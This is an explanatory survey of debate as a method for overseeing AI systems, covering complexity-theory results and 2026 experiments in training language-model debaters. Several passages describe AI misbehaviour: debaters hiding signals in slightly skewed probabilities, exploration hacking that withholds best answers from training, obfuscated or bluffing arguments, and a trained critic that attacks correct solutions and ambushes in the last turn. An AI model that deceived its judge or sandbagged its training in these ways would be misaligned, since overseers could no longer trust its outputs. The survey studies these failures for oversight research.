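In an interactive proof, a verifier tosses coins and questions a single prover, who has unlimited computing power and may lie. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives the usual conditions. If the correct answer is yes, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability above 2/3, and if it is no, no prover can make it accept with probability 1/3 or more. IP is the class of problems with such proofs. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan proved that IP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, and Shamir then proved that IP = PSPACE.

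The main idea fits into a small example. Suppose the prover has to say how many of the four settings of the bits $x$ and $y$ make "$x$ or $y$" true. The answer is three. The polynomial

$$f(x,y) = x + y - xy$$

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of $f$ over the four settings. Adding up over $y$ first gives $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = x + 1$, and $g(0) + g(1) = 3$.

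Suppose a lying prover claims that the sum is four. The verifier asks for the polynomial $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1)$. Since $g(0) + g(1) = 3$, the prover has to send a false polynomial, such as $h(x) = 2x + 1$, for which $h(0) + h(1) = 4$. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes $f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 5 + 1 = 6$. But $h(5) = 11$, so the verifier rejects the claim. The two polynomials agree only at $x = 0$, so if the verifier picks from a field of 101 elements, the chance of missing the lie is 1 in 101. With more variables, the prover sends a polynomial for each, and the verifier replaces the variables with random numbers one at a time. Shamir's proof extends the method to formulas with alternating quantifiers.

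The random number replaces Bob, who chooses what to challenge in a debate. A wrong count of primes may come from an error in just one half of the range, so somebody has to know which half to challenge. But a wrong polynomial has wrong values almost everywhere, so the verifier can challenge it at a random point. In the 2018 theorem, where the judge is an explicit polynomial-time algorithm, adding a second debater therefore does not enlarge the class of problems.

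### Human judgement as an oracle

The verifier in the example has to evaluate the formula at $x = 5$, a value that is neither true nor false. The same problem arises in the two-prover theorem when an oracle represents human judgement. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but nobody can extend that person's judgement to a clause whose bits equal 5.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Chang and colleagues prove that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, using an oracle that answers yes or no for every string of bits. The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers yes for an odd number of the strings of length $n$. A machine with polynomial memory can do this in the same way as it counts primes.

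A single prover cannot convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer. Suppose the number is odd and the verifier accepts this claim with probability above 2/3. Changing the oracle's answer on one string that the verifier queries with probability below 1/3 makes the number even, so the verifier should now reject. But a prover who behaves as if nothing had changed can still make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3, which the definition forbids. Almost any string works. For $n = 100$, a verifier that makes a million queries includes the average string with probability around $10^{-24}$. Chang and colleagues show that a randomly chosen oracle makes IP smaller than PSPACE with probability 1.

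Two debaters can handle the same question by repeatedly halving the set of strings, as in the prime debate, except that Alice says "odd" or "even" instead of giving counts. For strings of length 100, one string remains after 100 rounds, and the judge asks the oracle about it.

The general proof still works with an oracle for the same reason. If the halving game ends at a step that queries the oracle, the judge makes that query, and no one needs the oracle's value anywhere else. The relativised theorem still assumes unbounded debaters. In the parity debate, Bob must know roughly $2^{99}$ of the oracle's answers to choose correctly in the first round.

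Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, trace the interest in debate to this difference. They cite AISI's alignment team, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is best read as a rule of thumb, because human judgement is not an arbitrary oracle. The parity question is also an extreme case, since changing any one of the $2^n$ answers changes the result. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough for computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that IP = PSPACE holds again if the verifier can query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle. The case for a second debater is therefore strongest when the result depends on individual judgements and those judgements have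 no known structure.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the oracle but dropped the requirement that the honest debater have unlimited power. They call their model doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient. The model describes a procedure of $T$ steps, some of which require a human judgement. One of their examples is checking a long contract clause by clause.

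The debaters and the judge can all query the oracle. A debater's query represents the model's learned prediction of what a person would say, while the judge's query represents asking an actual person. Only the judge's queries count towards the human effort.

Suppose that Alice claims the procedure ends in yes and Bob claims it ends in no. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole procedure, including her prediction wherever it asks for a human judgement.
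2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and carries out that one step, asking a person if necessary. Alice wins if her entry is correct. Otherwise, Bob wins.

If the answer is yes, Alice runs the procedure, writes a transcript of it and wins no matter which entry Bob names. If the answer is no, Bob runs the procedure himself and compares his run with her transcript. He wins by naming the first entry that differs, which must be wrong because every entry it depends on is right.

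The honest debater needs about $T \log T$ steps, because simulating each of the $T$ steps also requires keeping track of positions in the transcript. The protocol needs at most one human judgement, however large $T$ is. If checking a contract takes a million judgements, a person has to make at most one of them to settle the debate. The judge's own computation takes time proportional to $\ell \log T$, where $\ell$ is the length of a question to the oracle.

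Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this as debate with cross-examination, which by their definition lets the judge read selected parts of a transcript. They also give a version without cross-examination, which uses the halving game and takes about $\log T$ rounds. In that version the judge must read full configurations, which takes time proportional to $S \log T$ for a procedure that uses $S$ units of memory.

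The definition limits only the honest debater's running time, and the honest strategy has to win against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. Because this winning strategy is efficient, the game has the same value when both debaters are limited to polynomial time. In the commitment game, the same limit changed who would win because it made the winning strategy unavailable.

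It also makes precise the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Lying takes Alice almost no computation, since she can write down any transcript. But Bob can refute any false transcript in about $T \log T$ steps, however much computation Alice uses. Alice cannot use an obfuscated argument in this game, because she has to show every step and Bob can repeat them all.

### When people do not always give the same answer

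Two people may disagree about whether a study is badly flawed, and one person's answer may change from day to day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider a random oracle, which answers yes to each question with a fixed probability. This makes the procedure's output random too, and the debate is about whether it outputs yes with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

Their protocol builds the transcript one bit at a time. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. A copy of each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. The protocol adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 if the sum exceeds 1, and sets the next bit to 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. If either copy picks at random, the result is random, so neither side can control it. This prevents Alice from choosing the noise, which she could do with the randomly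 moving marker.

Bob can stop the debate at any point and dispute the latest probability. The judge then asks people that question many times and compares their answers with Alice's figure. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides the verdict.

Their example is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study because of a clear methodological flaw and predicts that three quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

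Small errors in many probabilities can add up, so the theorem also requires the procedure to be $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of a final yes by less than $K\delta$. The honest debater then needs about $K^2\, T \log T$ steps, and the judge needs about $K^2$ human answers. When the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. When it is no, an honest Bob limits her chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer.

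The condition excludes some natural procedures. Suppose a contract passes only if reviewers approve all of its 1,000 clauses, and each clause has a 99.9% chance of approval. The contract then has a 37% chance of passing. If Alice understates every clause's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, that chance drops to 13.5%, so $K$ must be more than 230. In general, the theorem saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of $T$.

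The constant is large even for small $K$. With $K = 1$, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this number need not grow with $T$, but they did not try to keep it small. They also verified a version of the theorem, with different constants, in the proof checker Lean.

### The price of efficiency

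The new guarantee covers fewer problems. The 2018 protocol can settle a dispute about a computation of $2^{1000}$ steps. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater has to run the whole computation, so $T$ can be at most polynomial in the length of the question. A person with enough time could check every step of such a computation without any debate, but debate saves nearly all of that time.

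The protocols also apply if Alice first has to propose something, such as a research plan, and then justify it. This covers NP with access to human judgement if the oracle is deterministic, and the problems in MA that satisfy the Lipschitz condition if it is random. This is close to the limit that Barnes and Christiano expected for polynomial-time debaters. The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the plan, so the time bound does not include finding it. If a good plan exists but Alice does not find it, the verdict can be wrong even if neither side makes a mistake in the debate.

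Brown-Cohen and colleagues still assume that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on every question, and that the judge's answers, though they may vary, define what is correct. They leave open what happens if the debaters predict people only approximately or if people are systematically wrong about some questions. Their slides for ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, list biased judges and obfuscated arguments as future work.

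The problem of obfuscated arguments returns once the transcript is too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from June 2024, considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts from its training data. The system may reach an answer in a few steps that no person can judge, while a version that people could judge might be as long as the training data. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, the longer version is only polynomially longer, but that can still be far too long.

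The obvious remedy is to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose the system takes 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full transcript would have a million entries. In a recursive debate, Alice writes the system's 1,000 steps, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 entries in total.

This works only if Bob can tell which of the 1,000 steps is wrong. The post models the system's learned knowledge as a second oracle, which can answer "I don't know". Alice can give definite answers to questions that this oracle can't answer. For example, she can divide the possible factors of a large number into 1,000 ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. Bob then has to expand all the steps to be sure of finding a false one, so the debate no longer saves computation.

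The post describes a way Bob might expose such bluffing. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. If she confidently gives a wrong answer, he can produce the factor and win. But he must be able to create solved examples that she cannot tell from the real question, and for some problems this seems impossible. One example is a proof-of-work puzzle, where a solution is an input for which a cryptographic hash function gives a prescribed kind of output, and making a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one.

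A reader objected that the fresh copy could say that it does not know. The reply was that this would count against Alice only if someone could show that the two questions were about equally hard, and that nobody yet knew how to formalise this usefully. A year later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) took a different approach, which requires the argument to be stable under small errors in its steps.

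## Newer theorems of 2025 and 2026 and the assumptions they keep

Doubly-efficient debate defeats obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step, so it cannot handle an argument that is too long to write out. Two later protocols let her expand only the part in dispute. Prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025, and a protocol that uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity followed in October 2026. A theorem from February 2026 instead concerns how much of a debate the judge has to read.

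### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to say which of Alice's claims is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give him an easier task. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to find a claim that he has misjudged:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
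3. Bob states a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether those answers would make the current claim true. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim and the debate moves on to it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

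Suppose Bob gives a claim a 70% probability and Alice says this is too high. She gains 0.7 times the stake if the draw makes the claim false, and loses 0.3 times the stake if it makes the claim true. If Bob's new estimates agree with his 70%, her gains and losses cancel on average. The stakes grow from round to round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, on average proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer.

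These rules remove the incentive to obfuscate. Suppose Alice wrongly answers yes and supports this with 100 subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob would find it 1% of the time. Here he can say that the answer is certainly no and that exactly one subclaim is false. He treats all 100 as equally likely to be false, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. Every draw then contains one false subclaim, which is consistent with his estimate that the answer is no, so Alice gains nothing from that round. If she pursues a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. She can only choose at random, so her average gain is zero.

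### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Bob can give the same estimates when Alice is right. Even if all 100 subclaims are true, he can say that exactly one is false, so the answer is no. His estimates are consistent with each other, and the human judgement at the end only shows that he was off by one percentage point on one subclaim. Alice can therefore gain almost nothing, even though Bob was completely wrong about the question.

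The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the claim. A step is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims can make him wrong about the claim by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In the example, $\rho$ is 100. If there are instead 99 subclaims, all true, and the claim holds whenever a majority of them do, Bob can deny the claim only by calling at least 50 subclaims false in every draw. He must then be off by at least 50/99 on at least one subclaim, so $\rho$ is just under 2.

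Stability lets an honest Alice recover whatever Bob's first error was worth. Let $e_0$ be his error on the original question, $e_1$ his largest error on the first set of subclaims, and so on. Alice always pursues the subclaim with the largest error, and each round's stake is $\rho$ times the one before. With a first stake of $s$ and $d$ rounds before the final judgement, her expected gains add up to at least

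$$s(e_0-\rho e_1)+\rho s(e_1-\rho e_2)+\cdots+\rho^{d}s\,e_d \;=\; s\,e_0.$$

The errors in between cancel. Bob is penalized for the original error however he spreads his doubts, either when his estimates become inconsistent or when a person judges the last subclaim. If the final stake is 1, an honest Alice can expect a total of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It used a different stability condition that required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the claim. The corrected version of July 2026 lets errors grow by a factor of $\rho$ at every level, but Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks by the same factor.

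### A guarantee for the average question

A dishonest Alice could still profit if she could tell where Bob's estimates were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed Alice there is a Bob whose estimates she cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. While Alice has a test that detects errors in his estimates, the proof adjusts the estimates to correct those errors. The number of adjustments does not depend on Alice's size, and the resulting Bob is a program that makes a limited number of calls to copies of Alice.

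Against this Bob, Alice's average payoff is at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as desired if Bob is large enough. Alice therefore earns less the more often she is wrong. An honest Alice does better, provided that the questions have stable arguments and she can answer every subclaim that might come up.

Because the proof builds Bob to fit a particular Alice, the guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. If nearly every question has a suitable argument, she answers less than a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of questions incorrectly at any close enough approximation to this equilibrium. The guarantee holds only on average, so the correct side may not win a given debate.

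Both debaters must play very close to optimally. With $\rho = 4$, ten rounds, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and a final stake of 1, each must come within about two billionths of the best payoff available to them. Bob must also be much larger than Alice. His size grows with $1/\eta^2$, which is more than $10^{17}$ in this example, and his size at least quadruples with each extra subclaim per round. For fixed $\rho$ and $q$, and a depth that grows with $\log n$, these requirements are polynomial in the length $n$ of the question, but they are hardly practical.

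The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find this Bob. Every adjustment in the proof uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run". AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes the exponential time as probably necessary. For practical training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent close to his best response. Experimenters have since tried the protocol with reinforcement learning.

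### How much of the obfuscation problem remains

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for the AI Alignment Forum, that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If a correct answer has no stable argument, Alice may not earn her reward by being honest, but she still gains nothing by lying.

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on the post that she admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about the problem. She said she had always seen the difficulty as recognising good arguments, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would not have realised that they threatened only usefulness.

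How much is lost depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. A mathematical proof in which every step must be correct is not stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence can make a debate stable. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But if the pieces share a source, the vote can be stable and wrong, and asking the same judges more questions cannot establish that the pieces are independent. The safety of a debate that relies on this method therefore also depends on that independence. AISI warns in its list that people's biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time.

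AISI also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, Alice may have to clarify a vague question before she presents any evidence, and a mistake there ruins everything that follows. The theorem treats such steps as known to everyone, including Bob, an assumption AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theorem assumes the debaters have similar abilities and access to the same learned rules of thumb. If Alice were a stronger model, she might find arguments that Bob could not handle, so a result like this needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". Barnes and colleagues needed a similar assumption for cross-examination, where Bob had to know what Alice would say. Here he needs to share her ability to spot errors.

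### Judging a debate from a few bits

In the 2018 theorem, the judge reads the whole transcript, which may run to millions of bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures how many bits the judge needs to read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the debater with the correct answer plays optimally. The judge may choose each bit based on the previous ones. The definition doesn't limit the debaters' computing power or the length of the transcript.

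The main theorem is that the functions a judge can decide from $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the help of a polynomial-length advice string, which may depend on $n$ but not on the particular question.

The proof that logarithmically many bits are enough adds a second stage to the 2018 form of debate. After the first stage, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit that computes the judge's verdict from the transcript. Bob either accepts these values or names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number and the values of the gate and its two inputs, which takes $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a circuit of $m$ gates, or 33 bits for a billion gates.

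The other half of the theorem is that such debates cannot decide problems outside PSPACE/poly. A judge who reads $k$ bits one after another can look at fewer than $2^k$ positions across all possible debates. If $k = a \log_2 n$, that is fewer than $n^a$ positions, which is polynomial. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge would never read, and the plan for what to read next fits into the advice string. This leaves a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge.

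Counting the places the judge might look also gives a minimum number of bits it must read. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach all $n$ of them, so it must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is 20, and according to the paper, around 20 are enough however hard the problem is. The upper bound in the proof can be several times higher because it depends on the size of the judge's circuit. With $n^3$ gates, the bound for the same question is about 63 bits.

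It would be hard to prove that any problem in NP needs much more reading than the minimum. A lower bound of $\log_2 n + 6$ bits would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates, while the best bound the paper cites for an explicit problem is about $5n$.

These numbers don't include the debaters' work. For a hard problem in PSPACE, the first stage still requires a debater who can find winning moves in the 2018 game. If Bob challenges a true count in the prime debate, Alice can win that stage with a false total. She then writes down the circuit's gate values correctly, so Bob has no false gate to name. The judge reads a few dozen bits, finds nothing wrong and accepts the false total.

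The bits show only that one gate is consistent with its inputs, so they are evidence for Alice's original answer only if Bob played the first stage optimally.

The debaters need less computing power if the problem has a small circuit. Alice then writes out that circuit's values for the question, and Bob only has to recompute them, much as in doubly-efficient debate. For the rest of PSPACE/poly, the theorem assumes "all-powerful provers". The paper leaves open whether a judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, or if some steps required human judgement.

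### Catching a false claim by sampling the evidence

Li and colleagues return to stable arguments with a protocol in which Bob chooses subclaims at random. In their example, an AI system has done some social science research and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

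Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice lists 66 of them, or two thirds, as correct and supportive. If her claim is false, at most 49 really are, so at least 17 on her list are not. Bob does not need to know which entries are false, because a paper he picks at random from the list has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of being one of them.

If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false entry makes her claim false. Bob has just a 1/50 chance of finding that entry by checking one paper at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain. The protocol lets him object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

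Fractional block sensitivity makes "too sensitive" precise for any rule that derives a claim from its subclaims. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse the conclusion. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

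$$\rho=\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\geq 1\ \text{ for every sensitive set } B.$$

With 66 papers on the list, a sensitive set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 for each is enough and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 4. It is exactly 4 if we use fractions of all the papers, because two thirds are listed and a sixth must be false. With 50 papers on the list, each needs a weight of 1, and $\rho$ is 50. If all 99 papers had to support the claim, $\rho$ would be 99.

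Bob also uses the weights to sample, picking subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's claim is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them would produce the true conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

This $\rho$ is the same number as in the corrected stability condition for prover-estimator debate, where it limits how well a dishonest Bob can spread his doubts. Here it limits how well a dishonest Alice can hide her false subclaims.

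Alice then breaks the chosen subclaim down in the same way, and after $d$ levels a person judges the last one. If the top claim is false, the last one is false with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho = 4$ and ten levels, that is one in $4^{10}$, or about one in a million, so roughly 4.8 million repetitions would expose the false claim with 99% probability. A complete tree with 99 papers at each step has $99^{10}$ final questions, or about $9 \times 10^{19}$. The saving depends on every step having a comfortable margin. If each step rested on 50 papers out of 99, Bob would have to run on the order of $50^{10}$ debates, or about $10^{17}$.

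### Honesty as a dominant strategy

An honest Alice beats every Bob in this game if she has an argument with low sensitivity at every step and can answer all its subclaims. Whatever Alice does, Bob's sampling rule almost certainly exposes a false answer after about $\rho^d \log n$ repetitions. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. The result holds for each question separately, so Alice's errors cannot concentrate on one topic as they can in prover-estimator debate.

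In prover-estimator debate, Bob may have to change his estimates when Alice moves her mistakes, but in the sampling protocol he can keep the same rule because it depends only on the argument Alice has presented. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training, though they report no experiments.

The advantage is smaller in a single debate. At $\rho = 4$ and depth ten, a lying Alice may lose only once in a million debates, so a training run that scores debates one at a time gives her little incentive to stop lying. Bob could also do much better than the sampling rule if he knew where the flaw was. The rule is close to optimal against every opponent only when there are enough repetitions to make Bob's victory almost certain.

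Bob also has to compute the weights, whose definition can involve up to $2^q$ sensitive sets for $q$ subclaims. For a majority vote, the weights follow from symmetry, but they may be harder to compute for an arbitrary rule. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule before the debate starts.

### A limit for all protocols of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that $\rho^d$ is close to optimal if human judgement is a black box. The proof covers argument trees in which every step has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and all the final questions are different. If Bob, playing honestly, and the judge together ask the oracle $m$ questions, then another oracle exists that reverses the answer at the top of the tree but changes their probability of accepting Alice's claim by at most $m/\rho^d$. The proof constructs this oracle by changing the answers to final questions that they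 seldom ask.

Bob and the judge would have to ask at least $0.98\rho^d$ questions, including Bob's own predictions of human judgement, to be right 99% of the time with both oracles. For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 10$, this is just over a million. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one question to a real person, but it does not violate this lower bound because Bob must first check the entire transcript.

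A better protocol would have to use something about human judgement other than people's answers to individual questions. The proof that IP = PSPACE does this for explicit algorithms, but Li and colleagues find it implausible for people, because it would essentially require the ability to "read the code" of a person's judgement. They suggest looking for weaker assumptions, or for ways to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

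If an argument is stable, Bob needs little knowledge to make his random choices, so he may not be needed at all. The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues omit him when the whole computation is fixed in advance and tolerates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong human answers. One of them needs a number of human answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, but is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. Li and colleagues show that tolerating this fraction of errors implies a sensitivity of at most about $1/\varepsilon$. Their own protocol covers cases in which Alice breaks the problem down during the debate, so neither result is a special case of the other.

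### The theorems side by side

Since 2018, theorists have reduced what the debaters must be able to compute, mostly by covering fewer problems. The table includes Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination argument and doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023.

| Result | Problems covered | Debaters | Judge | Equilibrium concept | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
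| Debate, 2018 | PSPACE | Unbounded | Polynomial-time, makes no errors | Dominant strategy for the side with the correct answer | Every question |
| Cross-examination, 2020 | NEXP | Unbounded, and Bob knows how Alice would answer | Polynomial-time, makes no errors | None given; a Stackelberg equilibrium makes it precise | Every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Procedures short enough to write out, with human judgements; $K$-Lipschitz if the judgements vary | Honest side polynomial-time, opponent unbounded | Oracle, fixed or random | Dominant strategy for the side with the correct answer | Every question |
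| Prover-estimator debate, 2025, corrected 2026 | Problems with stable arguments | Alice can answer every subclaim; Bob is larger than Alice by a bounded factor | Oracle, used on the last subclaim | Stackelberg, with Alice first | Average over questions |
| Debate query complexity, February 2026 | PSPACE/poly | Unbounded | Reads $O(\log n)$ bits, makes no errors | Dominant strategy for the side with the correct answer | Every question |
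| Fractional block sensitivity debate, October 2026 | Problems with stable arguments | Alice can answer every subclaim; Bob runs about $\rho^d \log n$ debates | Oracle, used on the last subclaim | Dominant strategy for both debaters | Every question |

### Assumptions that no theorem has removed

Each of these protocols reduces a large question to a small one and treats the judge's answer to the small one as the truth. Doubly-efficient debate allows random variation in the judge's answers but not systematic bias. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who find every negatively worded claim improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could word them in her favor. If Bob predicted the judges' biased answers, Alice could catch him in an inconsistency, because the judges' own probabilities may be inconsistent. If he gave consistent estimates instead,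 he would disagree with the judges. Irving agreed that such a bias could make the full argument unsafe even before a debate protocol shortened it, and AISI lists the problem as open.

The protocols for stable arguments also need a correct rule for combining subclaims. In the example with the papers, a debate can establish exactly how many papers support the claim. But if journals rarely publish results against the claim, most papers may support it even though it is false, and perfect play by both debaters would not correct the verdict.

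At least one debater must also be able to find the honest moves. Li and colleagues no longer require Bob to know which subclaims are false, but Alice must still answer every subclaim and have a stable argument. A system may know things for which no such argument exists. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without seeing any translated text. Its reasons for choosing a word may be spread across everything it has read, so an honest Alice could lose when defending a correct translation.

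Debaters can convey other information even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this in the random-oracle version of doubly-efficient debate. With $K = 1$, the judge accepts a stated probability within about 1/600 of the measured one, so Alice can state her probabilities slightly too high or too low to signal some hidden fact and still win. The information in the transcript can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob check for biases that persist over many rounds, which limits this particular trick but gives the judge more work.

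Finally, every guarantee in the table is about strategies that exist, but training still has to find them. One obstacle on AISI's list is exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them. AISI researchers are still looking for a protocol that provably prevents this.

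## What trained debaters do in the experiments of 2026

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on supervising stronger AI systems should focus on what those systems learn from training. In 2026, several teams studied this in practice by training language models to win debates.

Most of the 2026 experiments used the same short format. Alice answers a question and explains her answer, Bob criticises it, and a weaker language model judges whether the answer is correct. Some versions add a rebuttal from Alice or a final reply from Bob. With so few turns, these experiments cannot test whether a long series of challenges can narrow a huge computation down to one small step, but they do show what happens when debaters learn to play through optimisation and the judge makes mistakes.

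The experimenters know the correct answers but don't use them in the debate training, so they can measure proposal accuracy, the share of Alice's answers that are correct, separately from verdict accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. The theorems are about verdicts, but proposal accuracy matters more if developers use only Alice's opening answer.

In an older experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters trained to win than with debaters that had only learned from examples. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain. However, the judge did about as well when the two arguments were written independently, so refutation, which decides the debates in the theorems,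 seems to have contributed little.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

In July 2026 a research team reported training debaters with reinforcement learning on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Both debaters were copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Another run rewarded Alice directly for correct answers, which gave a rough upper limit.

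Proposal accuracy rose in every run, and debate ended between the baseline and the upper limit. But in the four-turn version, verdict accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, because the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. Bob had learned to attack every solution harshly, whatever its merits. He also learned to agree at first that the solution was correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

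Both trends can occur together, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at first 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right about 77 of the answers. Later, 80 answers are correct, but Bob's attacks have cut the acceptance rates to 20% and 5%, so the judge is right about only 35. A correct answer is now four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so training still favours correct answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, likewise says that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

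This is the reverse of what the theorems guarantee. They assume a judge who makes no errors, and that assumption failed here. If harsh language sways the judge, a harsh attack on a correct solution may be Bob's best move, and training may have brought him closer to optimal play in the game he was actually playing. The judge who mistakes 91 for a prime creates the same problem.

The team blamed the rules, under which Bob gains only when the judge rejects the answer and also speaks last. In the PSPACE theorem, Bob also has to argue for a false answer whenever Alice is right, but he cannot win there if she plays well. The team suggested penalising Bob when Alice shows that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

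The published curves come from a single random seed, although the team's other runs looked similar. The team also put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the model had largely mastered these problems before training, which they think is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). When the judge was a copy of the debaters' model, debate no longer clearly beat the baseline, and the harsh critiques still appeared, though more slowly.

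The result is modest evidence that debate can improve a model's answers, and stronger evidence against relying on the verdict of a trained debate, at least with a judge this weak. Human judges might resist shouting better than Llama did, but noticing a tactic may not be enough to resist it. In the detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 13 judges alluded to a bias when they explained their verdicts, and 8 of them still sided with the debater who had used it, about the same proportion as among the other judges.

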